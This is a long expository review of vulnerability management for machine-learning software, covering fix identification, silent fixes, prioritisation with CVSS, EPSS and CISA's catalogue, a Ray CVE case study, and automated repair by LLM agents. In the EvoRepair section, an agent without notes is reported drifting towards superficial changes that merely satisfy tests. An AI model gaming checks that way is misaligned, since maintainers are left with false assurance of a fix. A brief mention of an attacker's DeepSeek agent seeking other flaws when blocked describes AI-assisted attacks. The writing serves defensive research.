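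Many training datasets treat every function that the fixing commit changed as vulnerable, which can mislabel harmless functions. *Enhancing Vulnerability Information Using Automated Analysis* (Dunlap, 2024) describes an example from a Go library. CVE-2023-28105 let a crafted zip file write outside the folder that the user had chosen. The commit that fixed it changed five existing functions, including unzipFile, which contained the flaw, and RemoveFile, which only became one line shorter. If RemoveFile were labelled vulnerable, a project that uses the library to delete files but never to unpack them would get a false warning. The advisory's text names a different function, Unzip, which the commit did not change. Users call Unzip, which then calls unzipFile.

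Google's Go security team identifies vulnerable functions by hand, which gave Dunlap a reliable set to test against. In 280 of the team's reports, the fixes changed 2,370 functions, of which the team listed 528 as vulnerable. Treating every changed function as vulnerable therefore gives a precision of only 22%. Recall is 90%, because another 61 vulnerable functions did not appear in the linked fixes.

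Dunlap's alternative gives a language model the advisory's description and one block of changed code at a time, and asks whether the change helps to fix that flaw. If the answer is yes for any block in a function, the function counts as vulnerable. The prompt can also include solved examples, which the program picks by finding changes with similar embeddings. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B with five examples, raised precision to 60%, while recall fell to 74%. On these reports, this means it wrongly lists about 290 functions instead of 1,842, but misses roughly 90 more of the vulnerable ones.

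Whether this is an improvement depends on what the list is for. A wrongly listed function produces an unnecessary warning, but a missing one can cause a tool to report a project as safe when it isn't. At 74% recall, the list would miss about one vulnerable function in four. The model's answers are therefore useful for ranking warnings, but not yet reliable enough to justify suppressing them. Newer models would probably do better, since Dunlap used open models from 2023.

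The test also covered only Go, whose programs are relatively easy to trace. Calls in machine-learning software are harder to trace. A Python program calls compiled code through an interface that many tools can't follow, and a library that uses Hydra may choose a function from a name in a configuration file. In TensorFlow, the model can determine which operations run. A crafted model triggered the empty-list flaw, CVE-2021-37689, so a developer could find no call to the affected function in the application's code and still be exposed.

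### Fixes that nobody announced

VFCFinder needs an advisory to start from, but developers sometimes fix a vulnerability without publishing one, which researchers call a silent fix. Dunlap counts a fix as silent if neither a changelog nor a security notice mentions it, even if the commit message does, since nobody can be expected to read every commit of every dependency.

His example comes from TensorFlow Models, a collection of models that Google maintains. Version 2.4.0 read YAML settings files with a loader that could run code contained in them. On 25 January 2021 a contributor demonstrated the problem and proposed switching to a safe loader. The maintainers accepted the one-line change the same day, and Google paid the contributor a small reward. The corrected version, 2.5.0, came out almost four months later, with no security advisory. During those months, anyone reading the public repository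 could see the flaw and its fix, while people who installed the package still got the old code. Another Python project, Django Tastypie, had made nearly the same change and published an advisory telling users to upgrade.

Once a fix to open-source software is public, attackers can read the commit. This makes it a weak argument for silence that announcing a vulnerability shows attackers where to look, as some developers believe. Silence also does most harm to careful users, such as companies that maintain their own forks and decide one by one which changes to copy. Delaying the announcement briefly, until a corrected release is available, is easier to defend.

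Dunlap's method for finding silent fixes, Differential Alert Analysis, runs the same scanner on the code before and after a commit and looks for alerts that have disappeared. Developers rarely fix false alarms, so an alert that disappears is more likely to have flagged a real flaw than an alert picked at random. An alert can also disappear from a file because the code moved to another one. To rule this out, the method counts alerts of each type in the whole project, the file, the function and the line, and reports a fix only if all four counts fall.

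On 67 known vulnerabilities in Python and Java projects, the method had 98% precision and 65% recall. Precision is probably lower on ordinary commits, because the known cases were all real fixes, whereas an ordinary commit may delete harmless code that had caused a false alarm. In a much larger search of four package collections, including Python's, Dunlap identified 382 fixes, 237 of them silent.

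Comparing a scanner's alerts before and after a fix can reveal only flaws that the scanner detects. This method is well suited to the YAML flaw because a rule can match the name of the unsafe loader. But the scanners that Shiri Harzevili and colleagues tested missed nearly all the known bugs in machine-learning libraries, so the method would reveal few of them.

### Language models as judges of commits

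A classifier can instead judge each commit directly. *From LLMs to Agents* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of doing this on PatchDB, a collection of about 12,000 security patches and 23,000 other changes. In the simplest, a language model received only the changed code. In another, it also received the commit message and any CVE number and CWE type. The researchers also built an agent that could request an analysis of the change or the commit message before answering. It had far fewer tools than agents that hunt for vulnerabilities, and could not run the program or look up a function's callers.

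Han and colleagues highlight 86% precision for the agent with GPT-4o, but at one point they call it accuracy. The agent's accuracy was 57%, well below the 75% of PatchFinder, an older tool. Han and colleagues do not report recall, but it can be calculated from precision and F1. The table applies the calculated recall values and the reported false-positive rates to a hypothetical project with 10,000 commits, of which 100 are security fixes.

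| Method | Implied recall | False-positive rate | Fixes found | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchFinder | 94% | 45.9% | 94 | 4,540 |
| VCMatch | 78% | 32.7% | 78 | 3,240 |
| RepoSPD, a graph neural network | 58% | 14.6% | 58 | 1,440 |
| GPT-4o, changed code only | 53% | 20.7% | 53 | 2,040 |
| GPT-4o agent | 41% | 14.4% | 41 | 1,430 |

The agent raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most fixes. RepoSPD found considerably more fixes with almost the same number of false alarms. None of the methods would be practical for scanning a project's whole history, since at least 96% of their alerts would be wrong. The paper's precision is high only because security patches were so common in the test. The reported figures imply that these patches made up more than half of it, although they are about a third of PatchDB. PatchFinder and VCMatch are also at a disadvantage here because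 they were designed to rank commits for a known vulnerability, and Han and colleagues had to adapt them to give yes-or-no answers.

The results with extra information provide little evidence about silent fixes, because a commit with a CVE number is almost certainly a security patch and a silent fix doesn't have one. Even with a CVE number, average accuracy across six models rose only from 54% to 57%. The newest model tested was GPT-5, from August 2025, so current models may do better.

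VFCFinder's CodeBERT classifier recognised 77% of the fixes in its test and wrongly flagged only 2.2% of other commits. In the same hypothetical project, those rates would mean 77 fixes found and about 220 false alerts. This looks much stronger, but the researchers had removed commits with security-related keywords from the harmless examples, which made the two groups easier to tell apart. The classifier's task within VFCFinder is also easier, because the advisory guarantees that there is a fix to find and usually narrows the search to a few dozen commits.

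### From a vulnerability to a remedy

Users don't always know what to do once the fixing commit is found. About 4% of the advisories with a known fix list more than one commit, often because the developers repaired several versions separately. In parse-server, a program for running application back ends, the older version needed more changes than the newer one, so the newer version's patch would not have fully fixed it. *COMPASS* (2026) uses language models to predict how several patches for one vulnerability relate to each other. The relationship matters in cases such as the vLLM flaw of November 2025, whose first fix was only a stopgap.

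An upgrade can also break the application that depends on the package. *Graph-Based Profiling of Dependency Vulnerability Remediation* describes a graph neural network that uses the possible execution paths through a package's code, and the parts a fix changed, to predict how the upgrade would affect the way the application works. This could help a team decide whether to upgrade at once or restrict access to the vulnerable code while testing the new version.

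Sometimes a vulnerability can be remedied in more than one place. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories on software that uses language models, and labelled a sample of them by how the system was exposed. In 37% of the sample, the problem combined manipulated prompts, careless handling of the model's output and permission to carry out actions. Removing the permission may protect users even if the prompt can still be manipulated, but someone looking for a single faulty function would miss that remedy.

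Ullman, Lazarine and colleagues have applied contrastive learning to this wider task in a paper on linking vulnerabilities in cyberinfrastructure (the shared computing systems that scientists use) to their remediations. According to Lazarine's CV, the paper was in its third round of review at the journal *Information Systems Research* in January 2026. It does not appear to have been published since, so there are no public results to judge.

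The ShadowMQ flaws suggest how to test such a system. Advisories for the affected model servers would all use much the same words, but the projects' remedies differed. A model that matches texts by their general meaning could easily match one project's advisory to another project's remedy. The incorrect advisory-remedy pairs used to train and test it should therefore include remedies for nearly identical flaws in other products, and for other versions of the same product.

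## Deciding which vulnerabilities to fix first

A team that has matched its vulnerabilities to fixes still has to decide which to apply first, because each upgrade takes time to test and may break something. There are too many new CVEs to treat them all alike. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in mid-November that the year's total had already passed 100,000.

The easiest way to prioritize vulnerabilities is to sort them by CVSS score, which estimates how much harm an attacker could do with a flaw and how hard the attack would be. The score does not measure how likely anyone is to attempt the attack, or whether an attacker can reach the flaw on a team's own system. Maintainers of a shared library also need to know how many other projects the flaw affects.

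### What each measure covers

In its usual form, CVSS version 3.1 adds two numbers and rounds the sum up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

exploitability = 8.22 × attack route × complexity × privileges × user interaction

A person picks a level for each factor, and the standard assigns it a number. Serious harm to confidentiality counts as 0.56, for example, and limited harm as 0.22. If a flaw seriously harms all three properties, its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87. If an attacker can also exploit it easily over a network, with no account and no help from a victim, its exploitability is

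8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

and the score is 9.8. If a victim has to do something first, such as open a web page, the last factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62 and the score to 8.8. Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a table based on expert comparisons, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. FIRST, the industry body that also maintains CVSS, publishes the estimates daily. The model is trained on recorded attack attempts, using such features as the CVE's age, the software's maker and whether exploit code is public. An EPSS score of 30% is the probability of an attempt anywhere in the world, not of a break-in at a particular company.

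A model that learns from past attacks may also become less accurate if attackers change their methods. The Hacker News' *CISA Flags Langflow RCE, Tomcat, and N-central Flaws as Actively Exploited* (2026) describes an attacker who used a DeepSeek model as an agent to direct attacks. When the target's restrictive settings prevented it from exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, the agent searched for flaws in other software by itself. If finding an alternative takes minutes, attackers may start using flaws they would once have ignored.

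CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue lists CVEs that attackers have already used. Several machine-learning tools were added in August and September 2026. CISA added Langflow on 5 August, and TWCERT/CC's *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報*, a weekly summary from Taiwan, lists Ray and MLflow, a program for tracking experiments. LiteLLM, which passes requests on to many language models, followed in September, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). A team that fixes only flaws with CVSS scores above 7 can miss some that are in the catalogue. One of the six that CISA added on 26 August scored 5.1, according to Poireault's *CISA Warns of Six Exploited Flaws in Microsoft, Linux and Citrix* (2026).

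Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a few questions whose answers lead to an action. Organisations can choose questions that suit their work. In June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which uses four such questions to set deadlines for US civilian agencies. They ask whether the CVE is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether success gives them total or only partial control. CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* gives the deadline for every combination:

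| CVE and machine | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed, not exposed | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not listed, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Listed, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and a check for break-ins |
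| Listed, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and a check for break-ins | 3 days | 3 days and a check for break-ins |

CISA tried the scheme at one large agency. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), published by Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, reports that only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities needed fixing within three days, while over 60% could wait for the next upgrade. The scheme reduces urgent work, but these percentages don't show whether it defers the right vulnerabilities.

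Reachability analysis adds whether the user's own program can ever call the flawed function, although it can miss calls in machine-learning software.

### Three flaws in one system

Suppose a company offers a language model to the public, and its software has three unfixed flaws. Flaw A, in an image library, has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS of 2%, but the company's program never calls the affected function. Flaw B, in the model server, has a CVSS score of 7.5 and an EPSS of 30%, and attackers can reach it. Flaw C, in the scheduler, has a CVSS score of 8.8, attackers can reach it, and CISA has listed it as exploited.

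To apply CISA's deadlines, suppose also that outsiders can reach the machine, that attackers can automate all three attacks, and that A and C give total control but B only partial control.

| Rule | Order |
|---|---|
| CVSS score | A, C, B |
| Likelihood, with known exploitation counted as certain | C, B, A |
| CISA's exploited list | C, then A and B together |
| Reachability | B and C together, then A |
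| CISA's deadlines, machine exposed | C (3 days and a check), A (3 days), B (14 days) |
| CISA's deadlines, machine not exposed | C (3 days and a check), then A and B (60 days) |

Flaw C should come first, and only the CVSS order puts another flaw ahead of it. Choosing between A and B is harder. CISA's deadlines put A first on an exposed machine because the directive's criteria include whether attackers can reach the machine, but not whether they can reach the flawed function.

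B is the better choice for this company to fix first, even if the company's reachability analysis is unreliable. If there is a 10% chance that the analysis missed a call to the vulnerable code in A, a rough index of A's risk is 0.1 × 2% = 0.2%, against 30% for B. An attack through A would have to do 150 times as much harm as one through B to make the two risks equal. We can't tell from the CVSS scores of 9.8 and 7.5 whether it would, because they are ratings and don't measure the amount of damage. However, the order could change within a day. If someone published an exploit for A and its EPSS score rose to 90%, A's index would rise to 9%.

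Thousands of other projects may call the image library function that this company never uses. The library's maintainers could therefore reasonably fix A before a vulnerability that is more likely to be attacked but is in a rarely used feature. The number of affected projects matters to them, even though it doesn't change the risk on one company's machine.

### Ray's CVE-2025-62593

Ray's developers disclosed CVE-2025-62593 on 26 November 2025 and released a corrected version, 2.52.0, the same day. To stop web pages from submitting jobs to a copy of Ray on a developer's own computer, Ray rejected requests whose User-Agent header began with "Mozilla", as browsers' headers usually do.

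*CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026), an article from Anyscale, explains why this failed. Firefox and Safari let a page's script change the label. Browsers also defend against attacks by keeping a page from one site away from other sites, but DNS rebinding can make a browser treat an attacker's site and the local copy of Ray as the same site. A developer who opened a malicious page, or merely received a malicious advertisement, could then run the attacker's commands without meaning to.

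Security databases rated the flaw quite differently. MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025) lists the score from GitHub, which assigned the CVE. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* and Cybersecurity Help's *Improper authentication in Ray* (2025) list lower ratings. GitLab's score is higher than Red Hat's, although both use the same version of CVSS.

| Database | CVSS version | Score | Label |
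|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| GitLab | 3.1 | 9.6 | Critical |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | 8.8 | Important |
| Cybersecurity Help | 4.0 | – | Medium |

GitLab and Red Hat agree on every factor except "scope", which records whether an attack can do harm beyond the vulnerable program's area of control. GitLab judged that it can, which adds 0.8 points to its score. A team that treats scores of 9 and above as urgent would have upgraded at once based on GitLab's score but not on Red Hat's. The Medium rating is based partly on the assumption that no exploit was public, although CISA had recorded a proof of concept two weeks earlier.

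A team that relied only on GitHub's score would have upgraded immediately in November 2025, which would have been a good decision given what happened later. But the same rule would have ranked the Ray flaw below every flaw that scored 9.8, and the score would not have alerted the team when attacks began.

CISA's own early assessment was less alarming. In a 28 November entry in the CVE record, it noted that a proof of concept existed, that attackers could not reliably automate the attack, and that success would give total control. Under the deadlines of June 2026, which did not exist yet, a vulnerability with this assessment could have gone unfixed for 14 days on an exposed machine and until the next major upgrade on a developer's laptop. The severity score was a better guide for the laptop.

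CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave agencies until 20 August to fix it or stop running Ray, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Saglam points out that only CISA's view of the attacks had changed, and that every release since November had contained the fix. The attacks probably began before the listing, since Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* already described the flaw as exploited by May 2026, citing VulnCheck's separate list. A team that waited for CISA to list the flaw would have lost about three months.

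EPSS might have filled that gap, but its published values for Ray are too inconsistent to use. SIRP's *CVE-2025-62593* gives 37% and CraftedSignal (2026) gives 0.37%, presumably because one of them made a mistake converting a fraction to a percentage.

CISA's November answers support the three-day deadline only for exposed machines. On any other machine, they give 14 days to fix a listed flaw. (Tenable states that a listed flaw that gives an attacker total control must always be fixed within three days, which contradicts CERT/CC's table.) CISA may have revised its answer about automation, or set the deadline with exposed machines in mind. OSV's record links to an analysis of the RondoDox botnet, a network of hijacked machines, which would fit with automated attacks.

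Exposure is also hard to judge for this flaw. Even on a laptop where Ray accepts only local connections, the developer's browser can carry an attacker's request to it. An agency that answered "not exposed" for such laptops could allow the most time to fix the machines that the advisory warns about. Upgrading does not fully protect a copy of Ray that strangers can reach directly, because Ray still accepts jobs without a login unless the operator turns on token authentication. Saglam calls the upgrade "the entire remediation" for this CVE but also recommends turning on token authentication.

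### Fewer assessments from the National Vulnerability Database

On 1 December 2025, five days after the Ray disclosure, NIST's *CVE-2025-62593 Detail* showed only GitHub's severity score and a note that NIST's own assessment was not yet available. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), where analysts traditionally added a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products to each CVE. Many security tools depend on this work, called enrichment.

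The analysts had fallen behind after a support contract lapsed in February 2024. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that an official investigation found a backlog of more than 27,000 by the end of 2025. Part of the work was unnecessary because nearly 80% of new records already came with a score. The investigators expected more than 60,000 new vulnerabilities in 2026, but the actual total has been far higher.

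On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now gives priority to CVEs in CISA's catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in certain kinds of critical software. It marks the rest "Not Scheduled", although anyone can ask for a review. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the kinds of critical software, which include operating systems, web browsers and backup software. Machine-learning frameworks and model servers are not on the list, so a flaw in one gets priority only if attackers have already exploited it, if the federal government uses the software, or in some cases if critical software depends on that software.

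Computer Weekly's *Surging CVE disclosures force NIST to shake up workflows* adds that NIST moved all unprocessed CVEs from before 1 March 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" group, except those that meet the new criteria. If the Ray flaw was still waiting in April and NIST did not count Ray as government software, the flaw would have regained priority only in August, when CISA listed it. Enrichment for such a flaw comes after the attacks it should help users prepare for.

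The practical loss is smaller for open-source packages than for many other products. GitHub's record for Ray included a score, two weakness types and the affected versions from the start. But users lose a second opinion, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own score if the organisation that assigned the CVE has supplied one. The Ray ratings show how much can depend on a single judgement. The arrangement may change again, because *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public in August for ideas on modernising the database.

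### Flaws without a CVE number

EPSS, CISA's catalogue and CISA's published SSVC answers cover only flaws with a CVE number. Many flaws in research repositories have none, perhaps because nobody reported them or because the developers fixed them silently. Even in vLLM, a widely used model server, the problem left by the incomplete fix of November 2025 was public for weeks without a CVE number.

If software that sorts vulnerabilities by score treats a missing score as zero, it will rank an unscored flaw in the code that receives a company's network requests below a harmless flaw with a score of 3. A person should therefore review any confirmed flaw that has no score.

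That person can still ask most of the same questions. Anyone can calculate a CVSS score, and SSVC's questions about exposure, automation and control don't require a CVE. For example, a team may have copied a research script that opens model files with pickle. If the team only opens its own files, the flaw can wait. If customers can upload models, anyone with an account may be able to run code on the server, and the team should replace the loader without waiting for evidence of attacks. Such evidence may never reach a public list, because the flaw has no CVE number.

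This approach doesn't scale to the 6.75 million unconfirmed alerts in the Indiana University collection. A team has to narrow down such a list before reading it, for instance by keeping only alerts in code that handles outside input. A trained model could help with this.

### Models that predict severity or rank flaws

AIBugHunter, the editor extension built around LineVul, estimates severity for functions that have no CVE. It converts a function's embedding into a single number, and training reduces the average squared difference between that number and the CVSS score of a known vulnerability:

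error = average of (predicted score − recorded score)²

A model trained this way learns to reproduce CVSS scores. Its training doesn't cover whether anyone attacked a flaw or how much damage the attack did. The predicted scores can still be useful for flaws that have no score, but the code of one function often lacks the information needed to score a flaw. A memory error that an attacker can trigger over a network may score 9.8, while the same error scores 8.4 if the attacker must already have access to the machine. The function's code can be identical in both cases, because the difference is in what calls it.

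A small average error is also weak evidence that a program ranks flaws usefully. If five flaws have scores of 5, 7, 8, 8 and 10, a program that gives every flaw the mean score, 7.6, has an average error of only 1.3 points but does not rank them.

In 2024, Ullman and colleagues published a multi-view ranking method in the *Journal of Management Information Systems*. A "view" is one kind of information about an item. For a vulnerability, the views might be its written description, its technical features and the machine on which a scanner found it. A multi-view model makes an embedding from each view and learns how to combine them. Unlike a severity model that uses only the function's code, it can in principle rank the same flaw differently on two machines.

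If a model is trained to reproduce an existing severity score, extra views help it copy that score more closely, but they do not by themselves make its ranking a forecast of harm. The ranking could predict attacks only if the model learned from data on past attacks, as EPSS does, or if the ranking turned out to match later attacks.

The Ray record shows how easily such a test could go wrong. Its description labels the flaw "critical", so a model could copy that rating without assessing the flaw. The current OSV version also links to CISA's catalogue, so a model tested on that version could "predict" exploitation from a link that did not exist in November 2025.

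A fair test of a learned ranking would use each record as it stood on the day of disclosure and train only on older records. Suppose 20 of the next 1,000 flaws are exploited and a team has time to fix 100. A random choice would include two of the exploited flaws on average. The learned ranking is worth using if its top 100 include more of the 20 than the top 100 by CVSS or EPSS. The test would miss attacks that nobody noticed, and it should run long enough to include cases like Ray, which took nine months to reach CISA's list.

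## Automated repair

A team's most urgent vulnerability may not have a patch yet, perhaps because the maintainers are busy or have abandoned the project. If a search finds no existing fix, someone has to write one, and researchers have tried using language models to do this. Their reported success rates range from 0% to 96%, partly because the studies tested different things and gave the models different amounts of help.

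### What makes a repair correct

A correct repair blocks the known exploit, preserves the program's intended behavior, and leaves no close variant of the flaw exploitable.

A function might receive a tensor and two dimension numbers, k and l, and look up the sizes of those dimensions. If the tensor has four dimensions, numbered 0 to 3, a call with l = 9 reads memory beyond the list of sizes. A developer thinking of images, which have height, width and colour, might fix this by rejecting any l above 2. The exploit would then produce an error message, but the patch would still be wrong in two ways.

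| Call on a tensor with four dimensions | Correct result | Patch that rejects l above 2 | Patch that checks l against the tensor | Patch that checks k and l against the tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1, l = 9 (the exploit) | Error | Error | Error | Error |
| k = 1, l = 3 (ordinary use) | Works | Error | Works | Works |
| k = 9, l = 1 (a variant) | Error | Reads outside | Reads outside | Error |

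*Checker Bug Detection and Repair in Deep Learning Libraries* (Harzevili, Mohajer and colleagues, 2024) describes a PyTorch function that had the mistake in the fourth column. The function checked l but not k, and the fix added the missing comparison. The check first converts each number to an unsigned integer, which turns −1 into a very large number, so it also rejects negative values.

A computer can run the first two tests if the project has a working exploit and a good test suite. The third is harder because nobody has a complete list of variants. Researchers often compare a patch with the developers' own fix instead. This comparison can reject a good patch that solves the problem differently, and it relies on the developers' fix being complete. The first fixes for vLLM's sparse tensors and llama.cpp's RPC server were incomplete.

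### Translating flawed code into fixed code

VulRepair, a 2022 system by some of the researchers behind AIBugHunter, treats repair as translation. It builds on CodeT5, a language model trained on program code. The model reads the tokens of a flawed C or C++ function and writes the repair one token at a time. The probability of a whole repair is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(repair | flawed code) = P(token 1 | flawed code) × P(token 2 | flawed code, token 1) × …

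Training on past vulnerabilities raises the probability that the model assigns to the repairs developers made. The model never runs the code it generates, so it can't detect when a repair fails.

Researchers usually scored such systems by exact match, the share of repairs identical to the developers' text. *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used a test set of 2,142 functions in seven programming languages. VulMaster, a successor to VulRepair that also uses the code's syntax and knowledge about weakness types, matched 28.94% of the repairs. GPT-4o matched 28.71% with extra training and a few examples in its prompt. Exact match counts a correct repair as a failure if it is worded differently, so these scores don't show how the other 71% of the repairs would behave when run.

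VulRepair and VulMaster do much worse on tests that run the code. *Learning from Repair Experience* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluated both systems on two collections of real vulnerabilities. Neither system fixed any of the 230 vulnerabilities in PatchEval, but that test is unfair because they are in Go, Python and JavaScript, and both systems were designed for C and C++. On 200 C vulnerabilities from SEC-bench, VulRepair fixed only 7 and VulMaster 19.

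### Prompting a language model

A general language model can attempt a repair without special training. The user supplies the flawed file and asks for a patch. Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vul4Py* on 100 vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. Each comes with a security test that fails while the flaw remains, and with the project's ordinary tests, which must pass before and after the repair. When a patch passed both kinds of test, two of the researchers compared it with the developers' fix, which is a partial check for variants.

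The models received the CVE number and the lines that the developers had changed, so they did not have to find the flaw. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly repaired only four of the 100 vulnerabilities, and GPT-4o repaired none. APPATCH, a specialized tool that selects the code relevant to a flaw before prompting a model, repaired two. Bui and colleagues had to adapt APPATCH from C and C++ to Python, so this result is weak evidence of how well the original tool works.

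The task's format may have contributed to these low scores. Each model had one attempt and had to answer with a diff, a list of changed lines in a strict format that a program can apply to the file. A model could identify the right fix and still produce a diff that doesn't fit the file. Bui and colleagues did not sort the failures by cause, so it is unclear how often this happened. On PatchEval, GPT-5-mini repaired 34 of the 230 vulnerabilities (15%) when Hu and colleagues prompted it without examples.

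### Agents that run their patches

An agent can look for the relevant code, edit it, run the tests and use any error message to revise the patch. In the shape-check example, its first patch might check only l. After finding that a test with k = 9 still reads outside the list, the agent might add the second check.

Bui and colleagues tried three general programming agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4, with a limit of 100 steps per vulnerability.

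| Method | Passed the security test | Also passed the ordinary tests | Judged correct by hand | Average cost per vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 51 | 43 | 41 | $1.32 |
| Trae Agent | 33 | 30 | 29 | $7.52 |
| SWE-agent | 27 | 24 | 22 | $1.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompted | 5 | 5 | 4 | $0.05 |
| APPATCH | 3 | 2 | 2 | $0.05 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.03 |

Agents cost more than prompting even per correct patch, at about $3.20 for OpenHands and $26 for Trae Agent, compared with $1.25 for prompting Claude Sonnet 4. But prompting Claude Sonnet 4 repairs only 4 of the 100 vulnerabilities.

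The same model did about ten times as well in OpenHands as with a single prompt, which is good evidence that running and revising patches matters. But the comparison favours the agents because they could run the tests used to score them. A maintainer with a new vulnerability report often has no security test, so someone has to write one before an agent can work this way.

Of the 119 patches that passed the security test, 15 failed the project's ordinary tests, though a few of these may have been correct patches that failed a fragile test. A manual check found that another six passed both kinds of test but left out conditions that the developers' fix covered. If the security test had been the only check, about one in six of the patches counted as successful would have been wrong.

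### Agents that learn from earlier attempts

Hu and colleagues' own system, EvoRepair (May 2026), keeps notes. After each attempt, a language model summarizes the flaw, the chosen remedy, what went wrong and a rule for similar cases. The same model then scores the note for quality and for how widely it applies. Before the next attempt, EvoRepair selects the ten notes most similar to the current vulnerability and ranks them:

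rank score = μ × similarity + (1 − μ) × note's score

where μ sets the balance between the two. The agent receives the top five.

In one example, a JavaScript program joined a file name to a system command, so an attacker could add commands by crafting the file name. Without notes, the agent drifted towards superficial changes that would satisfy the tests. When given a note from a similar flaw, it passed the file name to the command as a separate argument. This repair is better because it doesn't depend on listing every dangerous file name.

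With GPT-5-mini, EvoRepair fixed 215 of the 230 PatchEval vulnerabilities (93%) and 174 of the 200 from SEC-bench (87%) in up to 15 rounds, each of which retried the vulnerabilities still unfixed. In the first round on PatchEval, it fixed 78 (34%). The same agent without notes fixed 194 by the end, so most of the increase came from retrying, and the notes added 21 repairs. The notes helped much more in one other case, raising Qwen3.5-Plus from 94 to 170 repairs on SEC-bench.

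The system retried only the patches that failed, and it apparently identified them with the same tests that determined its score. A maintainer with equally good tests could do the same. Without such tests, an agent might submit a wrong patch in the first round and never retry it, so the first-round figure is a better guide to performance in that case.

Hu and colleagues also tried replacing the notes from earlier attempts with patches that developers had written for similar vulnerabilities. The patches lowered GPT-5-mini's first-round total from 78 to 57, while the notes raised it to 105, but the patches helped three of the other four models.

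### Checking the diagnosis before writing a patch

An agent that misunderstands a flaw may write a patch that passes its own tests but leaves the flaw in place. *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) is meant to prevent this by separating diagnosis from repair.

Three agents first investigate the vulnerability report independently. One traces whether an attacker's input can reach the suspected code, and another builds a program that triggers the flaw. The third lists the inputs that a patch must block, including variants, and the ordinary inputs that must still work. A reviewing agent then looks for contradictions and reruns the triggering program. It is not allowed to treat agreement among the agents as evidence, since they could all have made the same mistake.

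Another agent then writes a patch and runs it against the whole list. A final reviewer sees the patch and the results but not the reasoning behind them. The design therefore includes all three tests of a correct repair. However, the agents write these tests themselves, so a variant none of them thinks of can still get through.

Shi and colleagues compared the system with two ordinary programming agents, Codex and OpenCode, on the 230 PatchEval tasks and 300 from SEC-bench. The table gives the better ordinary agent's result in each case.

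| Model | PatchEval, EviRepair | PatchEval, ordinary agent | SEC-bench, EviRepair | SEC-bench, ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.1% | 87.8% | 96.3% | 90.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 73.0% | 67.4% | 94.0% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 67.0% | 89.0% | 82.7% |

EviRepair had the best result in every row, but with DeepSeek on PatchEval it led by three tasks, which could be chance. The choice of model made a larger difference on PatchEval than the choice of agent. The average improvements in the paper's abstract, 16.37% and 40.33% on the two collections, do not follow from its detailed results.

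EviRepair did worst on repairs that involve many files. Only seven PatchEval tasks required changes to three or more files, and it solved none that required changes to four or more. Its diagnosis describes one root cause and one attack route, which suits a missing check better than a flaw in how several parts of a program interact. It also had no advantage on flaws that let an attacker make a server send requests, probably because the test environment had no network access and the agents could not reproduce the attack.

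### Scores that do not form a ranking

EvoRepair's 93% and EviRepair's 89% are results on the same 230 vulnerabilities, but for different tasks. EvoRepair received the location of the fix and had up to 15 rounds, while EviRepair started from a description and had one run of up to five hours. The two also used different models.

| System | Test | Help supplied | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Vul4Py, 100 tasks | Location of the fix, and the tests | 41%, after a check by hand |
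| EvoRepair | PatchEval, 230 tasks | Location of the fix, and up to 15 rounds | 93% |
| EvoRepair | SEC-bench, 200 tasks | Description and sanitizer report, and up to 15 rounds | 87% |
| EviRepair | PatchEval, 230 tasks | Description only | 73–89% |
| EviRepair | SEC-bench, 300 tasks | Description and sanitizer report | 89–96% |

The two SEC-bench rows also cover different flaws, because only Shi and colleagues used the collection's 100 from Google's OSS-Fuzz. The sanitizer reports for these 100 flaws show where the program crashed, and even the ordinary agents repaired 75% to 94% of them.

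The 41% on Vul4Py is not evidence that Python flaws are especially hard to fix. Claude Sonnet 4, which dates from May 2025, is much older than EviRepair's models. Vul4Py is also stricter because people checked the patches that passed, which neither of the other studies did. Comparisons within one study, with the same model and tasks, are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

### Repairs to machine-learning libraries

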